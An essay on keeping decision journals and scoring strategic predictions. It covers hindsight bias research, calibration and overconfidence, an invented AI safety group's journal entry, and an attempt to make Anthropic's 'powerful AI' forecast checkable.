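# Decision journals and scoring one's own strategic predictions

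## What a decision journal records and which errors it exposes

A decision journal is a dated record of a decision, written before the writer knows the outcome. The writer records what they chose and why, which options they rejected, and what they expect to happen, with a probability for each result. Months or years later, they compare the entry with what happened. Investors and managers keep such journals, mostly in private, and some grant-makers do something similar when they write forecasts about their grants.

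A journal entry records probabilities ("70% that the new hire is still here in a year") and the reasoning behind the decision. The probabilities can be scored, but only over many entries. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't show a mistake, since about three in ten such events should happen. The reasoning can be checked for a single decision. Suppose a charity funds a research team because the team says it already has its data, and the paper comes out two years late because the data did not exist. The charity can learn from that one entry, whatever probability it wrote down. But reasoning without a probability is hard to test, because someone who wrote only that a project would "probably work" can reconcile almost any result with that.

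For an organisation, the entries that matter most contain strategic predictions, meaning forecasts on which its choice of direction depends.

### Why memory cannot replace the record

In 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and, three months later, the Soviet Union, two psychologists tested the common belief that people remember what they expected. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a technical report published as a journal article in 1975, describes how they asked students at two Israeli universities for the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip. One outcome for the China trip was that Nixon would meet Mao at least once, and one for the Soviet trip was that the two superpowers would agree on a joint space programme. Nobody told the students that there would be a second round.

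In a second round, between two weeks and about eight months later, the researchers asked the students to fill in the same probabilities again. Anyone who had forgotten a number was asked to give the one they would have given at the time. The researchers changed the order of the outcomes so that nobody could simply repeat a string of answers. Each student then marked which events they believed had happened.

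About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, 57% tended to remember giving lower ones, a margin that chance could easily produce. The upward shift seemed to be more common after a longer delay, with 84% of students showing it after months and 67% after two weeks, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. According to the line the researchers fitted through the typical answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance, and then believed it had happened, would remember having said about 61%.

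Misremembering predictions also makes it harder to learn from them, which is more worrying. The students' original predictions were fairly good, but they had ruled out too much. They believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened. These were real surprises, but most of the big surprises were missing from the numbers the students later remembered. In Fischhoff and Beyth's example, a person gives an event a 30% chance, it happens, and they remember having said 50%. They resolve to be ready next time for anything that looks like an even chance, so they are unprepared again when the next event they rate at 30% happens.

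The study also included students who had made no predictions and only tried to reconstruct what they would have said. Their answers leaned the same way to a similar degree. So there is little sign that stating a probability protects one's memory of it, and forecasters have to rely on the written number.

The pooled analysis covered one set of events and 116 students. Only about half of those who had made predictions were in class for the second round, though the researchers reached some of the rest by post. But professionals seem to recognise the pattern. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which uses the Nixon experiment in its advice to analysts, remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events they are following.

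### Hindsight bias, and how far a written record corrects it

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency for an event to seem more predictable once people know about it than it did before. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature that by then ran to more than 800 papers, explains it roughly in terms of memory, causal stories and motives. Learning an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it, while those that don't fit stay in the background. People then build a story about causes. Before the event they could see many causes that might lead to many results, but afterward they have only one result to explain, and the better the story, the more inevitable that result looks. If the story comes easily, they mistake the ease for certainty. The bias also grows because people like to think that the world is orderly and that they are perceptive.

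Roese and Vohs describe three layers of hindsight bias: memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), a belief in inevitability ("it had to happen"), and a belief in one's own foresight ("I knew it would happen"). It is still reasonable to learn from results. A doctor who sees a tumour on today's X-ray should treat it. According to Roese and Vohs, the error begins when someone uses today's X-ray to judge a doctor who had only last year's.

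A written probability deals with the first layer completely if the writer goes back and reads it, but it may do little for the other two. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested a similar practice, preregistration, in which scientists file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see any results. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that, among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, those who had preregistered found their results about as expected afterwards as those who had not (a correlation of −0.01). The presenters reported how expected their results felt, and nobody compared their answers with an earlier number, so the result concerns only the feeling of having known. It suggests that filing a prediction will not by itself make people feel suitably surprised.

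Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's (1991) meta-analysis found that hindsight bias is small on average, with a correlation of 0.17, and estimated that it would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task. The replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* covers a related experiment by Fischhoff, in which some people learn an outcome and try to answer as if they had not, and lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) did replicate the bias in the design that matters more for a journal, where people recall their own earlier numbers. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome even though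 their sense that it had been foreseeable fell.

People sometimes remember their predictions as further from the outcome than they were. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports that people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 remembered, a week after her defeat, rating her chances higher than they had. Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic than they had been. This probably strengthens the case for writing predictions down. A careful person could allow for a memory error that always ran in the same direction, but the direction seems to depend on who is remembering and how they feel about the result.

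The usual argument for decision journals includes the claim that hindsight bias leads to overconfidence, but the support for that claim is weaker than it looks. Roese and Vohs write that people who feel they saw the last outcome coming trust their next prediction too much, and they cite an experiment with horse-race bets that points that way. However, Silverstein (2025), who set out to test the link in the dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no empirical evidence for it, only a long history of speculation. The link is plausible, but the case for a journal should not rely on it too heavily.

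### Calibration, discrimination, overconfidence and outcome bias

With the original numbers on paper, a forecaster can look for errors that have nothing to do with memory.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Well-calibrated forecasts are not necessarily useful, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, an article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide whether to take an umbrella.

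That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If a colleague forecasts a 90% chance of rain on half the days and a 10% chance on the other half, and it rains at those rates, the colleague is just as well calibrated and far more useful.

Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are more extreme, or ranges that are narrower, than the outcomes justify. A builder who is 90% sure of finishing each job on time, but finishes only 70% of them on time, is overconfident. Muehlhauser uses the same figures to illustrate how people without training tend to perform.

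Unlike forecasting errors, outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision. Suppose a man lets his home insurance lapse, the house does not burn down, and his brother congratulates him on the saving. The lack of a fire did not make the decision any better. Scoring probabilities will not expose this error, but the record of reasoning can, because it preserves what the person knew and weighed when they chose.

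### Where the practice comes from

In *Managing Oneself*, the management writer Peter Drucker (1999) recommended a version without probabilities, which he called feedback analysis. Whenever you make a key decision, you write down what you expect to happen, then compare it with the results nine or twelve months later. He intended it to help people discover their strengths, and wrote that it had shown him, to his surprise, that he understood technical people well and did not get on with generalists.

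Drucker claimed that an obscure German theologian invented the method in the fourteenth century, and that its adoption by Calvin and Ignatius of Loyola explained why their two movements came to dominate Europe within thirty years. He gave no source for this. In the same article he said he had used the method for 15 to 20 years, but in a passage quoted in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* he said 50. He died in 2005, so the two figures cannot both be right, and this is the kind of error the method is meant to prevent.

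Investors had their own reason to adopt decision journals, because luck plays such a large part in their results. The Rational Walk's *The Power of Investment Journals* warns that poor decisions can make money and sound ones can lose it, and presents a journal as the way to tell them apart. On the website Farnam Street, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin recalls asking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what single thing would improve an investor's performance. Kahneman told him to buy a very cheap notebook and keep track of his decisions. Farnam Street's *Decision Journal* provides a template for recording the rejected alternatives, a probability for each outcome, and how tired the writer is.

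Forecasting tournaments let people compare their accuracy with that of others, which a private notebook can't do. Many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them all. The best-known tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, compared ordinary volunteers with professional analysts at forecasting geopolitical events. Muehlhauser reports that the combined forecasts of the best volunteers repeatedly beat those of the analysts, who had access to classified information. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had begun to attach probabilities to its own grants, hoping to measure its accuracy later. Its work on risks from advanced AI was among the hardest cases because it relied on speculative forecasts about events decades away.

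### Overconfidence that comes from urgency

Research groups, funders and campaigners in AI safety try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and they have to choose what to work on long before most of their forecasts can be checked. Many of them believe that little time is left. They may be right, but this sense of a near deadline can also make them overconfident. Such urgency-driven overconfidence can be about three different things.

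Overconfidence can affect capability forecasts, which predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Someone who works every day with alarmed colleagues may go from thinking "this could well happen by 2029" to being 95% sure of it, without any new evidence.

A deadline can distort a team's forecasts about its own plan. A team that thinks it has eighteen months may give itself a 90% chance of finishing a new safety test in four months, partly because the plan would make no sense if the test took ten. This is a delivery forecast, which predicts whether the team will finish its own work as planned. The team may then put 80% on the big AI companies adopting the test. This is an impact forecast, which predicts whether the work will change what others do. In both cases the team bases its probability on the deadline when it should use its past record.

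It can also attach to the lack of alternatives. "There is no time for anything else" is a separate claim from the timeline, though it sounds like a consequence of it, and it concerns options the speaker may never have listed. This claim is the hardest of these to score because no event on a given date will show it to be false. The probabilities in a journal are of little help here, so a reviewer has to rely mostly on the list of rejected options.

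Errors of memory can lead people to overrate their own foresight. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people gave repeated estimates as a short sequence of events unfolded, then tried to recreate those estimates afterwards. They accurately remembered the pattern of their growing confidence but placed it too early. The sequence took less than a minute, so the result is weak evidence about memory over years. But if something similar happens over longer periods, a person who came to believe in short timelines in 2025 might later remember having believed in them in 2023, and credit themselves with more foresight than the record would justify.

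A forecast of a short timeline is not necessarily overconfident. Suppose one person gives a 25% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to run a research laboratory without human help, and another is 97% sure that no system will manage it before 2045. The first forecast may sound alarmist and the second sober, but the second is much more confident. It allows only a 3% chance that such a system will appear during almost two decades of fast-moving technology, while the first allows a 75% chance that none will appear by the end of 2028. Either forecast might be justified, and so might a high probability on a near date if the evidence is strong enough. But if the things the second person calls 97% certain happen only 80% of the time, that person is overconfident.

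## Writing the entry when the decision is made

Someone reviewing a decision a year later has only what the writer recorded at the time, so each field should help answer a question the reviewer will have. Farnam Street's template lists eight items, and the Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* lists six. The two lists largely overlap. A fuller entry can also include the strongest reasons against the decision, what would reverse it, and a review date.

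### The decision, the alternatives and the beliefs

The entry opens with the date and a sentence or two, clear enough for a stranger to understand, on what the organisation will stop doing as well as what it will start. The reviewer uses the date to work out what the group could have known. If a surprising AI model comes out a week after the decision, the group can't be blamed for ignoring it.

The entry then lists the options the group rejected, with a reason for each. A reviewer can use this list to compare the choice with the alternatives and to see whether the group considered any. The group should write down its reasons because people misremember what they wanted. *Positive Illusions* (2005), which reports two year-long studies of graduating students looking for jobs, found that the students thought their preferences had been more consistent than the ones they had actually expressed.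 Those with this illusion felt better during the search and received more job offers, so they had little reason to question it. Similarly, a group that chose a project because it was cheap may later believe that it had always cared most about speed.

The beliefs field lists the claims that would have changed the decision if the group had thought them false. This record lets a reviewer notice when a plan worked for the wrong reasons. In Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin*, the investment strategist gives the example of a stock that rises for very different reasons than the buyer had in mind.

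### The strongest reasons against

The main experimental support for this field comes from quiz questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they favour and neglect the rest. They gave 73 paid volunteers general-knowledge questions with two answers to choose from, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong it was, which took about three minutes a question.

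Without listing reasons, the 68 volunteers with usable data were 72% confident on average and right 63% of the time. When they listed reasons, they were 70% confident and right 67% of the time. Their overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so without listing reasons the volunteers did only slightly better than that. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or more.

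The second experiment tested a shorter exercise on 200 new volunteers. After choosing an answer, some wrote one reason for it, some wrote one reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing an opposing reason improved calibration. The average squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of right answers fell from 0.015 to 0.009. Overconfidence in that group also fell, from 7.4 points to 5.2, but this could have been chance. Many people found the task hard. Of the 66 people asked for an opposing reason, eleven wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of their answer, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

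Koriat and colleagues concluded that only the reason against had helped, but their results are less clear. In the group that wrote one reason of each kind, the calibration score fell from 0.012 to 0.006, which is the same improvement, though it was not statistically significant. A further 44 people who wrote both reasons before choosing an answer showed no improvement. The researchers noticed that people who wrote both reasons often used the second to qualify the first. A journal writer can avoid this by making each reason against stand on its own, unlike "The sprint will work, though it may be tight", which is really a reason in favour.

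People may also write a good objection and then ignore it. In the first experiment, volunteers were more confident when their first reason for the chosen answer was stronger (a correlation of 0.66), but the strength of their first reason against it had almost no relation to their confidence (−0.02). It might help to write next to each objection how much it changed the probability, although the experiments did not test this.

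*Categorical Confidence* (1983) suggested that asking for contradicting reasons may work mainly as a hint about which way to change one's numbers. That would help an overconfident forecaster but harm one whose numbers were already right. The report came from Decision Research, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had worked on the original experiments.

Asking the writer what they don't know may avoid this problem. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) define an unknown as something that should change your confidence if you found it out. They asked some people to list unknowns before giving a probability, and others to consider the case for an alternative answer. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more, and it lowered confidence only in areas where people had been overconfident. It takes only a line or two, so it seems worth adding to the field.

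However, quiz questions are very different from strategic decisions, and the best test on real decisions found no benefit from first listing reasons for failure. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers with a case heading for trial to state the minimum result they would count as a win and the probability of getting it. The researchers could follow the cases of 481 lawyers to the end, and had asked 212 of them for reasons they might fail before they gave a number. Average confidence was 64.3% both in that group and among the rest, but only 57% of all the lawyers reached their goal. In both groups, lawyers who gave a probability above 60% were clearly overconfident.

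Unlike a student taking a quiz, a team forecasting its own project has a stake in the result, some control over it, and often a need to sound sure. So listing reasons against a plan may do little to correct the team's probabilities when the decision is made. The list is still useful at review. If the project has failed, the list shows whether the team gave the cause too little weight or never thought of it, and these mistakes call for different remedies.

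### Expected results, state of mind and reversal

The expected results are the predictions the group will later score. Each needs a probability and wording precise enough for someone else to judge whether it came true. They should include results the group would dislike.

The lawyers' later reports show why the goal itself has to be in writing. After the cases ended, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked the lawyers whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was. About 66% said they had, but only 57% had. The lawyers had been 64% confident, so scoring them by their own reports would make them look slightly underconfident when they were overconfident. Two thirds of those who missed their goal were still pleased with the outcome.

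The writer also records whether they are tired, rushed, elated, or facing a deadline. Good moods are worth noting because they may cause overconfidence, as the title of *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* claims. One entry can't show that tiredness caused a bad decision, but after twenty or thirty entries a group can check whether the decisions it made when tired or rushed turned out worse than the others. If there is a deadline, it helps to record who set it, because a funder's closing date is a real constraint, while "we have to decide this week" may only reflect the group's sense of urgency.

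In the reversal field, the group records what evidence would make it change course and what it would do then. Agreeing on this is easier before anyone has put months into the plan. A reviewer can later check whether the group kept to its conditions or quietly changed them. Mauboussin similarly suggests that investors work out in advance how to respond if a company misses its quarterly target, an idea he bases on the checklists pilots follow when an engine fails.

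The entry ends with the review date, or several dates if the predictions come due at different times. Each date goes in a calendar with the name of the person responsible for the review.

### Choosing what to record, and protecting the record

The Alliance for Decision Education advises against using a journal for every decision, because it becomes tedious. For an organisation, a reasonable rule is to write an entry when a decision commits several months of work, closes off an option that would be hard to reopen, or depends on a forecast about AI. The rule should also cover decisions to turn something down. It's better to set the rule in advance, because people who choose case by case may record mostly the decisions they feel good about, and their score will be poor evidence of how well they predict the outcomes of their other decisions.

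It is easier to admit doubt in a private journal, but sharing the journal makes an awkward prediction harder to forget. Muehlhauser warns that people can want to appear confident or loyal to a group more than they want to be accurate, and both pressures can affect a shared journal. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published some forecasts about its grants and tracked others privately. A small group could share the entry but have one person hold the individual numbers until the review.

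People should write down those individual estimates before the discussion. As Muehlhauser notes, combining several people's judgements often beats relying on any one person's. Much of that advantage disappears if the director says "80%" first and everyone else adjusts towards it. Writing the numbers down first also records how much people disagreed. A median of 70% means something different when the estimates run from 65% to 75% than when they run from 35% to 90%.

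To stop anyone from rewriting the entry later to look better, the group can email a copy to someone outside the group on the day of the decision, or keep the entry in a document that stores every version. If people change their minds, they add a new, dated number and leave the old one in place.

### How entries fail

The most common failure is probably to write the reasons after making up one's mind, so that the entry reads like a defence of the decision. Similarly, according to *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians often anchor on their first diagnosis, and may then look for information that supports it or distort what they find to fit. Filling in the fields in the right order doesn't always prevent this. Koriat and colleagues pointed out that they couldn't stop volunteers from silently choosing an answer before listing any reasons. It's safer to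 start the entry while at least one person in the group still prefers another option, and have that person write the reasons against.

Another mistake is to describe only the favoured option. If the chosen plan gets a page and the alternative gets only "carry on as before", a reviewer can't tell whether the alternative was worse or was just never worked out. Each serious option needs at least an expected result and a cost.

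If an entry has no review date, people reopen it only when something reminds them of it. Dramatic failures and welcome successes are the most likely reminders, so the group learns from an unrepresentative sample of its decisions.

### An invented example

Suppose a ten-person AI safety group is four months into a three-year programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Its members now expect that AI systems will do all AI research without human help by the end of 2028. They decide to drop the programme and spend six months building evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. The group, its entry and all the numbers are invented.

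| Field | What the group wrote |
|---|---|
| Date and decision | 5 October 2026. Stop the interpretability programme today. All ten people build evaluations for dangerous behaviour in AI systems until 5 April 2027. |
| Options rejected | Continue the programme: its main results are due in mid-2029, which is too late. Split the team in half: both halves would be too slow. Run a one-month pilot with three people: no time. |
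| Beliefs | AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Interpretability results that arrive after that will not matter. AI companies will use tests from outside groups. Six months is enough to build them. |
| Strongest reasons against | Our last two projects took about twice as long as planned. Only two of us have built an evaluation before. Other groups already work on similar tests. If automation comes later than 2028, we will have given up the programme for nothing. |
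| Unknowns | Whether any company will give us access to its models before release. Whether another group is about to publish the same tests. |
| State | Written at 6 p.m. after a two-day retreat. Most of us are tired, and alarmed by last week's AI news. We set the deadline for this decision ourselves. |
| What would reverse it | If no company has agreed to try the tests by 15 January 2027, or the first version is more than four weeks late, five people return to interpretability. |
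| Review dates | 15 January 2027, 5 April 2027, 14 January 2028 and 15 January 2029. The operations manager runs the reviews. |

Before the discussion, all ten members wrote down their own probabilities for five predictions, and the group adopted the median for each. The predictions are still in first-draft wording, and several would be hard to settle as written.

| Prediction | Kind | Lowest | Median | Highest |
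|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 | Capability | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| An AI system will complete a month-long research project without human help by the end of June 2027 | Capability | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| A first version of the evaluations will be ready for outside testers by 15 January 2027 | Delivery | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| The full set will be finished by 5 April 2027 | Delivery | 50% | 85% | 95% |
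| A leading AI company will use the evaluations in a decision about releasing a model by the end of 2027 | Impact | 20% | 60% | 80% |

The entry already has some weak points. The group gives itself an 85% chance of finishing in six months, although it has written that its last two projects took twice as long as planned. Like the lawyers, its members listed a good reason for doubt and stayed confident. They rejected the pilot in two words, and nobody estimated what a month's delay would cost. The person who gave automation by 2028 only a 35% chance might have objected to rejecting the pilot this way.

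## Turning a strategy into predictions that can be checked

The sprint group now has five predictions, but it can't score them until it has worded each one so that a stranger could decide whether the event happened. It also needs to know which predictions its choice depends on.

### Three kinds of forecast in one decision

A strategy for AI safety usually depends on forecasts of capability, delivery and impact. It helps to keep these separate because the evidence for each is different. A team can check a delivery forecast against its own past projects, and a capability forecast against trends in what AI systems can do. An impact forecast depends on people in other organisations, whom the team may barely know.

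The sprint could be a mistake if any of the three is wrong. If AI research becomes fully automated only in 2033, the group will have given up a programme it had time to finish. If the evaluations take a year to build, companies may already have made the decisions the group hoped to inform. If the group finishes on time but no company uses the evaluations, the work won't change how companies release models.

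The group's median estimates were 70% for automation by the end of 2028, 85% for finishing on time and 60% for a company using the evaluations. By the group's own reasoning, the sprint beats the old programme only if automation comes that soon and a company uses the evaluations. If those two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, even though each is more likely than not. The calculation leaves out the 85% because a company can use the evaluations only once they exist, so the 60% should already allow for delay.

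The group can also check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose companies would ignore the tests if they came late. Then a 60% chance of use and an 85% chance of finishing on time imply a 71% chance of use if the tests are on time (0.60 ÷ 0.85). If the group looks at its record and lowers the chance of finishing on time to 30%, it must also lower the chance of use to about 21% (0.71 × 0.30).

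### From a vague hope to an event

The group's members would probably say in conversation that "the sprint will influence the labs". The table shows how they might turn that into a prediction they can check.

| Wording | What is still unclear |
|---|---|
| The sprint will influence the labs. | Which labs, what counts as influence, and by when |
| A leading AI company will use our evaluations in a decision about releasing a model by the end of 2027. | Which companies are "leading", what counts as use, and how an outsider would know |
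| By 31 December 2027, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI will publish a result from our evaluations. | Whether a blog post by one employee counts |
| By 31 December 2027, at least one of those five companies will publish a system card for a released model that includes a result from our evaluations. | Whether an altered version of the tests counts |

A system card is a company's description of a new model and the tests run on it, so the last version of the prediction has a source as well as a date. Under the settling rule, an altered version of an evaluation counts if the company names the group's evaluations as the origin, and a mention without a result doesn't count. If two of the companies merge, the merged company takes their place. Someone outside the group reads the system cards and decides whether the prediction came true at the review on 14 January 2028.

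The group then needs a new probability, because it gave 60% to a company "using" the evaluations, and a company might use them privately and publish nothing. The narrower event is less likely, so the group might give it 30%. It could add a separate prediction that an employee of one of the five companies will confirm in writing that the results affected a release. This prediction is closer to what the group cares about, although a friendly contact may exaggerate.

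Vague words like "leading" and "use" have made forecasts hard to judge for decades. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone can check the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Muehlhauser admits that precision takes skill and effort, and that his colleagues at Open Philanthropy often wrote forecasts too vague to judge because what mattered most about a grant was too hard to state exactly. A group can still write down a vague expectation if it doesn't plan to score it.

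### Base rates and ranges

A good starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. The sprint group's last two projects both took about twice as long as planned, so it finished neither on time. Two cases are too few to justify a forecast of 0%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the count, which gives (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 25%. The group can then adjust for what is different this time. All ten people will work on the project, which should help, but only two have built an evaluation before. Being short of time does not justify raising the forecast from 25% back to 85%, which would take a very good reason.

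It's harder to find a base rate for something that has never happened, such as the full automation of AI research, but a forecaster can sometimes find one for a step along the way. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says he thinks breakthroughs that push progress in automating software engineering well above its trend happen roughly once every ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next eighteen months is about 14%. A forecast that depends on such a breakthrough in that time should probably not be much higher.

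For dates and quantities, a range gives a reviewer more information than a yes-or-no forecast. The group might write that it sees an 80% chance of finishing between 15 March and 20 December 2027, a 10% chance of finishing earlier and a 10% chance of finishing later, with a 50% chance of finishing by 1 July. If it writes many such ranges, about eight in ten should contain the true date. Ranges also make contradictions easier to spot. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance of finishing by 1 July can't consistently give an 85% chance of finishing by 5 April.

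### The option nobody took

Before choosing, the group can forecast the same result under each option. It might give a 30% chance that a system card will include its work by the end of 2027 if it runs the sprint, and 10% if it carries on with interpretability. If it then runs the sprint, it can score only the 30% forecast, so it can't check the 20-point difference that justified the choice.

The group can get some indirect evidence. Other teams will continue working on interpretability, and the group can forecast whether companies will use those teams' results. The three-person pilot that the group rejected would also have helped, because the group could have watched both kinds of work for a month. A funder with many similar applications near its cut-off could choose among them by lot and compare what happened to the winners and losers, but a group of ten makes too few similar decisions to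 do this.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead if the condition depends on later events. The group has agreed to send half its people back to interpretability if no company has agreed to try the tests by 15 January 2027. So the forecast "if all ten of us stay on the sprint until April, a company will probably use the tests" may well be true, but mostly because the group will have cut the sprint back in the cases where no company was interested. It doesn't show that the sprint makes companies interested. To compare the options, the group should make its forecasts conditional on the choice it makes on 5 October 2026.

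### Distant questions

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead, but he could learn little from old ones. Many were too vague to judge. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000. The two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. Muehlhauser usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether the questions had been hard. The forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had gone back to check them. Few studies could show which methods improved forecasts, and it was unclear whether their lessons would apply to a grant-maker's forecasts.

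The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoided most of these problems and included questions about events up to 25 years ahead. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and most of the "long-term" results covered three to five years. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that experts' accuracy declines towards chance after five years. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline in the figures than he had assumed. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023.

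The sprint group can't wait until 2029 to find out whether it should have dropped its programme, so it needs earlier indicators. One of its predictions is that an AI system will complete a month-long research project without human help by the end of June 2027. To judge how informative the result would be, the members should estimate how likely this is if full automation is coming by the end of 2028, and how likely it is if it isn't. Suppose their estimates are 75% and 25%. They give full automation a 70% chance, so the overall probability is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60%, which matches their median.

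If an AI system completes such a project, they should raise their automation forecast to 0.525 ÷ 0.60, or about 88%. If it doesn't happen, they should lower the forecast to 0.175 ÷ 0.40, or about 44%. If they thought the indicator equally likely in both futures, the result shouldn't change their forecast. Writing the two conditional numbers in the journal makes it harder to explain away a miss in July.

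The risk is that the indicator may not track the distant event. Greenblatt describes a similar problem in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take people. Greenblatt had expected this length to be about four times greater for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but he later put it at around twenty times. On such tasks, an AI system can write its own tests and keep trying until its work passes them. He thought AI systems' judgement in less clear-cut cases was improving much more slowly.

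If the "month-long research project" involves writing a large program with obvious tests, an AI system might finish it while fully automated research is still far off. The sprint group should say what kind of project counts. For example, the group could require the system to choose its own experiments and interpret the results.

### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sent the US government recommendations for its AI plan. In a post about them, the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, describing systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Late in 2025, Greenblatt tried to turn this into a forecast that someone could judge right or wrong.

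Greenblatt first had to guess the probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in the document it submitted, Anthropic wrote only that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The post attributed the forecast to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and noted that one miss at that probability wouldn't be strong evidence against the company's judgement.

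Greenblatt then had to define the event being predicted. Amodei had written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI system working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Greenblatt took this to mean that AI systems could do almost all of three kinds of work without people: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast clearly false. He chose July to be generous, since he would normally take "early 2027" to end in April.

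He expected AI research to be the easiest of the three to settle, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best system private. His test also defines failure more clearly than success. If AI systems can do AI research alone by July 2027 but can't do most office jobs, people could still argue about whether Anthropic was right.

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than the trends suggested. To have something to check before then, he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen first. He based the steps on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress, and shortened its timeline to 60% of its original length. On this schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five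 times as productive by September, and would do virtually all their work by December. Greenblatt expected them to be about 1.75 times as productive at the end of 2026. He also wrote down that he would raise his 6% to about 15% if the June milestone was met.

This makes Anthropic's forecast much easier to follow, but Anthropic didn't write the schedule. If AI systems miss the markers, it may be partly because Greenblatt misjudged how the company expected AI to progress.

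As of early December 2026, the limited public evidence suggested the prediction would not come true on time. The Blaze's *Anthropic files IPO paperwork as company jockeys for AI dominance amid losses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October IPO prospectus presented the country of geniuses as something the company hoped to achieve. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* reports that Tao Lin, a safety researcher at the company, personally thought broadly superhuman AI was likely to arrive around the end of 2027, which would be about six months too late.

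But seven months remained before Greenblatt's deadline, and progress was fast. An outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That speedup isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's markers, because a company can also speed up by hiring people and buying more computing power. In 2026 Greenblatt also raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. The sprint group gives the same event 70%.

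Anthropic may also miss its forecast partly by choice. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The original forecast made no exception for a deliberate slowdown, so a reviewer should still score a miss as a failed prediction. But the reviewer should also record the reason, because a forecast that fails when people slow down is weaker evidence of how hard the technology is to build.

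### What counted as 90% of the code

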